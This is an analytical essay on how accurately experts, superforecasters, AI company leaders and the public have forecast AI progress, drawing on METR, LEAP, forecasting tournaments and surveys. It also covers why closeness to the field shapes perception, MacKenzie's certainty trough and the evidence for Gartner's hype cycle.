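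METR's past trends point to earlier dates, though the comparison is rough because the trends describe 50 percent success. At the slowest pace METR has fitted, a doubling every 196 days, a record of 1.5 hours would reach 3.7 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in August 2027. At the pace since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours by the end of 2026. The median member of every group, including superforecasters, expected slower growth than any of these trends.

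On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success. This was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. Nearly all the growth that the three groups expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

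The December forecasts of experts and the public differ little, but the two groups would interpret the same result differently. A superforecaster who expects eight-hour tasks in 2028 would consider Mythos a little early, while a member of the public who expects them in 2037 would conclude that much of a decade's expected progress had already happened.

The public changed its mind the least over the nine months, though it should also have changed the most if slower expectations lead to larger surprises. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 of a level, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters' most common answer had been that AI would be a technology of the decade, and by the spring of 2026 it was a technology of the century.

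The public may not have heard about most of the results that changed the superforecasters' minds, or may doubt that one can infer much about society from test scores. Either way, the public's small revision resembles the polls after Sputnik, when many people had no expectations for the satellite to contradict. Forecast errors measure how far events exceeded people's expectations, but people can be badly wrong about AI for a long time without noticing.

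### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd, who joined LEAP as a panelist in August 2025, forecast that the best model would score 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In LEAP's survey, only 23 percent of experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to come close to a perfect score by the end of 2030.

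Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on test design, although it reflects prices and demand as well as capability.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Second, Todd misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. On an S-shaped curve, the step from 2 to 4 percent is about as large as the step from 10 to 20 percent. Scores will seem to leap once they leave the bottom of the scale if a forecaster instead expects a rise from 10 to 12 percent to take about as long as the rise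 from 2 to 4.

LEAP's coding question shows how unreliable a single comparison can be. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

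However, the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers and the experts' 14 percent means about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. By that combined count, the advance was from three problems to five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent, so the forecast was certainly too low, but "five years early" overstates how precisely the error can be measured.

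### The tournament of 2022

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and LEAP is too young for most of its questions to have resolved. An older study avoids both problems. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

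| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave a 24.6 percent chance to the AI results that later occurred, while superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records, gave 9.7 percent. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. They gave the Olympiad result only about a 2.3 percent chance, yet Epoch AI considered it weak evidence of new capability. A modest advance can greatly surprise forecasters if it happens to cross a medal threshold.

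Results on other topics make the experts' lead on AI harder to interpret. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but their optimism there was mistaken. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

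Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

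### What AI researchers expected

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered another survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

These researchers know far more about AI than the public does, and many build it, but their median forecast of 2054 missed by 28 years. That median means only that the typical researcher thought the chance of success would reach one half by then. The same person may have seen a small chance of success within two years. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, gave success a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

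Other forecasts gave earlier dates that were still too late. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. Those with low forecasts often argued that such problems need deep new concepts and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored this record or thought AI had made it irrelevant. Knowing the history made forecasts worse because it was a record of human mathematicians.

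Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the forecasts may include some time for publication.

Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT's release and concluded that they were about right overall. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. These findings can both be true, since language was only one part of the 2016 list and advanced faster than much of the rest.

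Experts' long-range forecasts have also moved in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey of some people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better than people, had moved from 2062 to 2076. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Different people answered those two surveys, but such a large change in one year suggests that specialists had seen something they did not expect.

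The dates are less reliable than the direction in which they move. Asking about the same thing in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task better than humans. Some of that gap allows for the time businesses take to adopt technology, but it's hard to believe that most respondents had a century-long plan in mind. A researcher who gives one date in one survey and a far later date in another may not have changed their mind.

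### Forecasts that were too fast

The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, predicted advances too early, though their error was small on a scale of decades. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that something they said would happen in six months will take six to 18.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman about coding and AI agents. The tracker covers the most attention-grabbing claims, which are unlikely to be the most careful, and grading by deadline makes an event that comes three months late as much a miss as one that never comes. The two assessments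 are therefore compatible, but five predictions are too few to show that leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early.

A more detailed test comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with its predictions, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 with data up to July 2026. At that pace, what the scenario expects in 12 months takes 16. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

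AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 drew 421 participants, mainly through the organisers' newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually of five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, 7 points too high on another, and about 13 and 20 points too low on the remaining two.

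The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about AI, predicting that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

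Even the accurate benchmark forecasts depended partly on timing. When the survey opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2 percent. Then, before 2025 began, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, and a few weeks later the final median was 40 percent, within a point of the actual best score at the end of 2025.

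### Familiarity, self-selection or luck

In these results, the people running AI companies were nearly right about the pace of progress, experts expected slower progress, and the public expected the slowest. Being closer to AI may make people better at forecasting it, but this order does not hold everywhere and has at least two other possible explanations.

Superforecasters are the hardest group to place in a simple ranking. In the 2022 tournament, they were well behind experts on AI but level with them over all the questions. By the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to beat their own benchmark, ForecastBench, by 2028, whereas experts said 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by July 2026 the results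 of AI agents and skilled human forecasters on that benchmark were statistically indistinguishable.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the idea that superforecasters have become the most optimistic group. It says many of them expected AI to win early because of how the benchmark works. ForecastBench compares AI with a single set of human forecasts from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance where access to data helps, and tests so many AI systems that one may pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a reason to play down their rivals. Its point still matters for inferring surprise from forecasts, since an early date can mean that the forecaster expects fast progress or thinks the test is easy.

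In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts, which suggests that familiarity with the technology is not what matters. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons among its four types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The conference researchers who said 2054 also knew AI well. Familiarity with recent results may matter more than understanding how the systems work. An economist who has seen METR's chart can extend the line as easily as an engineer, and in the tournament, extending the line was at least as good as individual judgment.

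Self-selection could produce the same ranking without any difference in knowledge. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, join a panel about it or found a company to build it. They would forecast fast progress in any decade, so their forecasts would be right whenever progress happened to be fast. Experts' excessive optimism about hydrogen and carbon capture fits this explanation, though they were not the same experts who made the AI forecasts. Company leaders also have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, because their investors are paying for it.

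In AI Digest's survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the year's questions than those who expected them later, and if anything did slightly worse. This is some evidence that optimism alone doesn't make forecasts more accurate. But nearly all the participants were optimistic by ordinary standards, so the comparison doesn't show how real sceptics would have done.

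Even when many AI forecasts turn out too low, luck is hard to rule out because the forecasts aren't independent. If 20 forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all 20 would be too low about once in a million times. But a model that is unusually good at mathematics tends to be good at coding too, which brings in revenue, so a single unexpected acceleration can make every forecast too low at once. Eighteen months of underestimates may therefore be the result of only one or two surprises.

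Ten years ago, the usual complaint was that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped and that people should discount its latest promises. This view was part of the reason Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Someone who applied that discount in 2025 would have forecast badly, but it would have worked well after many earlier announcements.

The gap between experts and the public is the best supported of these findings, because it appears in most of LEAP's comparisons and in the tournament's results on other subjects. The evidence for smaller differences among experts, superforecasters and company leaders comes from a short period of fast progress, when knowledge and enthusiasm lead to the same forecast. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general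 intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A few years of slow progress would be a better test, because well-informed forecasters should then lower their expectations before enthusiasts do.

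## How closeness to the field changes what people see

Computer scientists and economists on the LEAP panel made similar forecasts, so knowing how AI works may not change people's expectations much. But other kinds of closeness to AI can change how sudden an advance looks. People may watch a model during development, know which attempts failed, follow the most informative data or use better tools than most people have.

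### Inside the workshop

Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model between two public releases, each a little better than the last. Its staff see ten small improvements, while its customers see one big one because they have no access to the versions in between.

Staff also know about failed attempts, which can make a success look more or less sudden. If each failure came closer to the goal, they will expect to succeed soon. If years of attempts all failed in the same way, staff may be more surprised than anyone when one works. An outsider who never heard of the failures has no reason to think the problem was hard.

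A specialist may also know which measure gives early warning of a jump. For the Atlantic crossing it was the range of aircraft, and for many AI tasks it is the number of mistakes per attempt. This helps only if the specialist knows it before the jump, and the right measure is much easier to pick afterwards.

### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026, a few months after new coding agents had changed his mind, Andrej Karpathy wrote on social media that people increasingly differed in their understanding of what AI could do. He thought that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and still judged AI by it, although companies had since released far better models. Even people who paid $200 a month for the best models might not notice much improvement, he argued, because AI had improved most at programming, mathematics and research, and less at search, writing and everyday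 advice.

Karpathy gave two reasons for this unevenness. Reinforcement learning works better on programs, which a computer can check, than on essays. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies put more effort into it. As a result, ChatGPT's voice mode could "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best coding model worked for an hour and successfully restructured a large program.

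Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When Willison asked it how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024, two years earlier. Many users would not guess that the model was so old, because an AI that can hold a spoken conversation feels as if it should be the most advanced one.

Even on METR's slowest trend, the time horizon grows 13-fold in two years. Someone who used only the voice mode between 2024 and 2026 would have seen almost no progress, then two years of progress at once when they first tried a new coding agent. They could sincerely report that AI had stalled and, a week later, that it had leapt ahead, even though the best models had improved steadily throughout.

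Karpathy's account is an informed observation drawn from his own social media feed, not a measurement. He is also an extreme case. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he was spending 16 hours a day instructing groups of AI agents. Test scores support his claim about technical work, since Epoch AI found an acceleration mainly on measures of mathematics and programming. But they can't show whether the models people use explain their opinions.

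### Who uses AI, and which AI

AI use at work varies greatly by industry. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 percent in the other seven industries. Gallup finds that AI raises productivity most for people who use it for coding and automation, which is consistent with Karpathy's argument.

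Senior people are more likely to use AI at work than those under them. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 69 percent of leaders used it at least occasionally, compared with 55 percent of managers and 40 percent of employees who weren't managers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. An executive who says AI has changed everything may be speaking to staff who have hardly tried it.

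Few people pay for AI themselves. About 3 percent of American households were paying for it in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures based on the bank's customers (New England Public Media, 2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers* cites a press report that 5 percent of ChatGPT's users had paid plans in late 2025. Most paying households spend about $20 a month, and far fewer choose the more expensive "pro" plans, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Very few households can have bought the $200 subscriptions Karpathy had in mind.

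The number of paying households had grown by about 10 percent in a year, but the number of users seems to have grown faster. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Most new users therefore probably use free versions or have access through an employer.

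Employers' subscriptions do not appear in household spending, but they seem to matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a survey of 2,021 Americans. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38 percent of those with free access used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 percent of those who paid for it themselves and 76 percent of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI could not tell whether better access leads people to use AI for work or people who need it for work get better access.

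Whether people pay for AI is also a poor guide to the quality of the model they use. The most common paid service in Epoch AI's survey was Microsoft Copilot, probably because Microsoft bundles it with its office software. A paying user may never have seen a coding agent. Companies update their free versions too, so someone on a free plan may get a recent model.

### Does using AI change people's opinion of it?

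A direct test of Karpathy's argument would randomly assign people to use either an old free model or the newest paid one, and later ask both groups how far AI had come. The available studies instead compare people who chose for themselves how much to use AI.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports an online survey in which opinions of AI's capabilities rose with use. Most non-users thought poorly of those capabilities, while both casual and proficient users had overwhelmingly positive opinions. But non-users made up only 6.5 percent of the sample, and their low opinion of AI may be the reason they don't use it.

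*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found much less difference. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers about how often generative AI makes mistakes, and use had no statistically significant effect. Attitudes mattered more. The odds of saying that AI often makes mistakes were roughly a quarter as high among people who considered it very or extremely useful as among people who considered it useless. But the analysis compared users and non-users with similar views of AI's usefulness, so it would miss any effect that use has by changing those views.

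The most informative comparison is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), for which Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026.

| Question | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average |
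| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% yes | over half yes |
| Does a task take a quarter of the time or less with AI? | 26% yes | 59% yes |

Only adults with jobs were asked about their own work, and only those who use AI at work were asked about time saved.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, says that the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities. The survey asked when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups' answers diverged for 2030. If outdated models were the main source of disagreement, the groups should have differed most about what AI can do now.

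These results fit Karpathy's point about technical work better than his point about old models. Anthropic's staff report saving much more time, perhaps because they have better tools, more practice or jobs that suit AI. Someone who has seen a day's work shrink to two hours may find it easier to imagine the same happening to other work. Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group, so the two groups seem to reason in similar ways from different experiences.

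The survey has some weaknesses that could hide a disagreement about the present. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of public respondents answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out. Anthropic's staff chose to work at an AI company, so their enthusiasm may have come before their experience. Their employer also ran the study.

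Self-reported time savings can also differ from measured ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks and underestimate how often they will use it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did when given the task. About a fifth of participants used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. Surveys that ask people how much they use AI and how much it helps probably contain similar errors.

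Experience also makes progress harder to judge. Axios cites an Anthropic report in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. As people learn to give better instructions, they get better results even from a model that hasn't changed, and may credit the model with their own improvement. If they move on to harder tasks as the model improves, they may overlook its progress because their failure rate stays the same.

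### Models that outsiders have not seen

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that people inside the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training results from future models months in advance.

A lead of a few weeks is too short to explain much disagreement. On the fastest trend METR has fitted, six weeks of progress lengthens the time horizon by about 40 percent. The gap would be much larger if companies held their models back. At that pace, a model released after a year's gap would have a time horizon 17 times as long as its predecessor's. The public would see a single leap, while staff would have seen the versions in between.

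*AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, November 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most capable models could be safely released, and some discussed keeping future models for internal use. The two companies' customers would then have no direct way to follow those models' progress.

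Insiders can also run their models for longer. In Parekh's illustrative comparison, a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory might use 31 million tokens, while a customer on a $200 plan could use roughly 3 million in the same period. A model can achieve more on a hard problem with ten times the computation, so a customer might get a worse result from the same model.

The employees in the Axios report were alarmed even though they see every intermediate version. Gradual progress can still be frightening, especially to someone who can see that it hasn't slowed down. Outsiders can do little to check such warnings because the evidence is inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen note that critics may see a warning as hypocrisy or marketing when it comes from a company racing to build more powerful AI.

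### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed an account of how trust in a technology varies with distance from it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, he studied the development of nuclear missile guidance systems and the disputes over how accurate they were. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that trust declines with distance.

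In MacKenzie's pattern, people who produce technical knowledge have many doubts about it, because they know how they arrived at each figure and what could be wrong with it. People who use the knowledge but don't produce it have few doubts, since they mostly see the finished result. Outsiders, such as opponents of the programme or supporters of a rival technology, also have many doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

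This could happen with AI. METR's staff know how uncertain their 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is. An executive who sees only the number may present it as fact, while someone who distrusts AI companies may dismiss it.

The survey evidence fits part of the pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 Americans in June and July, 15 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure what effect it would have on the country, compared with 7 percent of light users and 5 percent of heavy users. However, the survey did not separate out people who build AI.

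Anthropic's survey can't fill this gap. It covered every department, so many respondents use AI models but don't build them, and it offered no "don't know" option. Their 91 percent agreement about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't suggest doubt. But MacKenzie was writing about trust in what a technology does, and a developer can distrust today's model while being sure the next one will be far more capable. The employees in the Axios report seem to hold both views. They think their models are too powerful to release because they don't trust them to be safe.

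MacKenzie's curve still places everyone on a single line, by their distance from the field. Axios describes a group that doesn't fit on that line, "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it. They would sit beside the enthusiasts if people were ranked by how much they know about AI, but beside people who think AI is useless if ranked by how much they like it.

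Young adults in the Annenberg survey similarly combined greater awareness of AI with greater pessimism about it. Among people aged 18 to 29, 89 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 47 percent expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, both the highest shares of any age group. Among people over 65, the figures were 69 and 30 percent. These figures don't measure how fast people think AI is improving.

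### When expertise misleads

Specialists have seen many apparent breakthroughs turn out to be artefacts of a test, and this makes them sceptical of the next one. The scepticism is reasonable, but it can lead them to miss a real break. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose that only one in ten of the apparent jumps a specialist has examined was real, so the specialist puts the odds that a new one is real at 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the jump is real than if it isn't raises those odds to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance, and the specialist still thinks the jump is probably not real. An outsider who started with even odds and saw the same evidence would put the chance at 75 percent.

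Over many such cases, the specialist will be right more often as long as one in ten is still the right proportion, but will tend to reject the rare jump that is real. If a new training method has made real jumps more common, the specialist's experience is out of date. Something similar happened to the experts who judged AI's chances on the Millennium Prize Problems by how slowly human mathematicians had solved them.

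Rules for analysing trends can cause the same delay. AI Impacts waits for a second surprise to avoid mistaking noise for a change, but an analyst who follows this rule will always recognise a lasting change of rate one data point late. When major releases are months apart, a member of the public who takes the first surprise as a lasting change may be right months before the analyst.

Specialists can also dismiss a product because its parts are old, as some AI researchers did with ChatGPT. They may be right that it contains little new science and still misjudge its importance. The engineer who recognised the parts of Levinthal's wireless sets could not tell from them how many households would buy a radio. That depended on price, convenience and what was on the air, and a shopkeeper might have known more about those things.

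### People who see no advance

Some people who use AI regularly have noticed little change. The journalists VandeHei and Allen describe a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations, and who doesn't understand the excitement. This manager is a composite, but Gallup found a similar pattern. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

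People who use AI for everyday tasks and see little progress may be judging accurately by their own uses. Once a model writes an acceptable email, a far better model will write another acceptable email. Everyday tasks are in effect a benchmark on which AI already scores close to the maximum, so a manager who uses AI for email has poor evidence about what the best models can do.

Rainie and Anderson found that 16 percent of Americans expected AI never to affect them significantly, while 18 percent said it already heavily influenced their daily routine. Gallup reports that Americans increasingly consider AI comparable to people at tasks such as driving a car or giving medical advice, although they still think people do these things better.

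A fifth of the adults in the Annenberg survey had not knowingly used AI in the past month. About one in five of these non-users had heard nothing about it. More than half of the non-users had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, so their impression of its progress came largely from other people's accounts.

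## Hype cycles and news coverage

News coverage of a technology can rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with how fast the technology is improving. The best-known description of these swings is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995 to help companies decide when to adopt a new technology.

### The five stages

In Gartner's model, expectations of a technology shoot up, collapse and then partly recover. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes what happens to both the technology and its reputation at each stage.

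| Stage | Attention and expectations | The technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity | Usually only laboratory prototypes |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Enthusiasm runs far ahead of results, and start-ups multiply | Early products work poorly, and hardly anyone has adopted them |
| Trough of disillusionment | Some trials fail publicly and media interest fades | Suppliers improve their products using early feedback |
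| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn where the technology works and what it costs | Better products appear, often with well under 5 percent of likely users at first |
| Plateau of productivity | People accept that the benefits are real | Mainstream use takes off, at roughly 30 percent of likely users |

Gartner now calls the first stage of the hype cycle the innovation trigger, and its *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) gives a product launch as one example.

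During the trough, a technology's reputation can get worse while its performance gets better. Suppose a new dictation program gets 60 percent of sentences right, and its customers expect it to reach 95 percent within a year. A year later it gets 70 percent right, and the disappointed customers no longer expect it to improve. Their expectations have fallen by 25 points, although the program has improved by 10. Someone who followed only its reputation would see a boom and a bust where an engineer would see a modest improvement.

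The model also suggests how gradual improvement could look sudden. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, which appears to reproduce Gartner's own explanation, says that business planners cope with too much information by ignoring all but the most visible trends. They notice a technology at its peak and again on the plateau, when competitors are using it successfully, but can easily miss the start of the recovery. Between the peak and the plateau, the technology may have gone from almost no users to nearly a third of its market. A planner who looked only at those two stages would remember a technology that suddenly started working.

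Some technologies skip the peak and trough. Linden and Fenn's examples are instant messaging and text messaging, which spread with so little publicity that many companies didn't realise how quickly they had matured. A lack of hype can therefore also make a technology seem to appear suddenly.

### What the vertical axis measures

In 2003 the vertical axis of Gartner's chart was labelled "visibility". According to CIO Wiki, Gartner changed the label to "expectations" in 2009 because a technology in the trough may still be highly visible through bad press. The difference affects how researchers can test the model. They can measure visibility by counting articles or internet searches, but to measure expectations they have to ask people what they expect or infer it from what people write or buy.

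Linden and Fenn explain that Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position by consensus, rather than taking it directly from either kind of measurement. They rely mostly on the level of hype in the early stages and give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption later on. The first peak and collapse therefore describe mainly the mood around a technology, while the later recovery also reflects real improvement. CIO Wiki summarises critics who object that the chart combines a curve of hype with a curve of technical maturity but gives no formula connecting them.

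Each technology also has its own vertical scale, so two peaks drawn at the same height don't show which technology people talked about more. A networking technique that interests only specialists may get less attention at the height of its hype than a consumer product gets on an ordinary day.

A single curve also hides differences between groups. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) argue that the model's loosely defined measure may not apply to everyone with an interest in a technology. They cite earlier work in which early adopters paid more attention to technical publications and late adopters followed the mainstream media. Specialists could therefore be past their enthusiasm or disappointment before most newspaper readers have heard of the technology. Explaining why experts and the public disagree would need at least one curve for each group.

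### How many technologies complete the cycle

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies follow the hype cycle because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Later researchers checked this against Gartner's own records.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found that the evidence did not match Gartner's reports well. They propose keeping the idea that expectations can peak, fall and recover, but looking for those patterns within existing models of how technologies develop.

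The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. TechRecipe reports that he found only a few of the more than 200 technologies on the charts had developed as predicted, including cloud computing and 3D printing. Mullany attributes the model's appeal to memory, because people tend to recall that the technologies they use today were overhyped at first and succeeded later.

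The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Many others become widely used without these swings. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, six in ten never recover. If every technology that recovers becomes widely used, these figures imply that only about half of all technologies reach that stage, made up of a fifth that recover and three-tenths that don't.

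These counts are rough, because they depend on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology and what they called it. A technology can vanish from the charts because it failed or because it was renamed. CIO Wiki, for example, traces data mining through "analytics" to "big data". It also says that about 65 of more than 250 technologies appeared on only one chart, which is too few to show a rise, a fall and a recovery. The counts are better evidence against Gartner's forecasts than against the idea that expectations overshoot.

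Studies that measure attention more directly find overshooting. Shi and Herniman write that most academic research on hype cycles has used patents, news coverage or search activity to confirm that they exist. One study they describe analysed several thousand stated expectations about biofuels in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2008, and found signs of the pattern in all three technologies it covered. This is consistent with The Economist's count, since bursts of enthusiasm can be common even if full recoveries are rare. Researchers may also be more likely to study technologies that already have a reputation for hype.

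The model is hard to refute because it has so many exceptions. Linden and Fenn allow a technology to take from two years to two decades to pass through the cycle. A technology may also split in two, disappear into other products, become obsolete or stay in the trough for years. "Phoenix" technologies, which Linden and Fenn say include AI, go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. They write that even a few prominent articles, or a lack of any, can restart the cycle for such a technology.

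The criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim that expectations can rise and collapse while a technology improves steadily. But an investor can't use the curve to predict whether an unpopular technology will recover. Hype also doesn't show that the underlying advance was small. High-temperature superconductors were also hyped, after a real jump in their record temperature.

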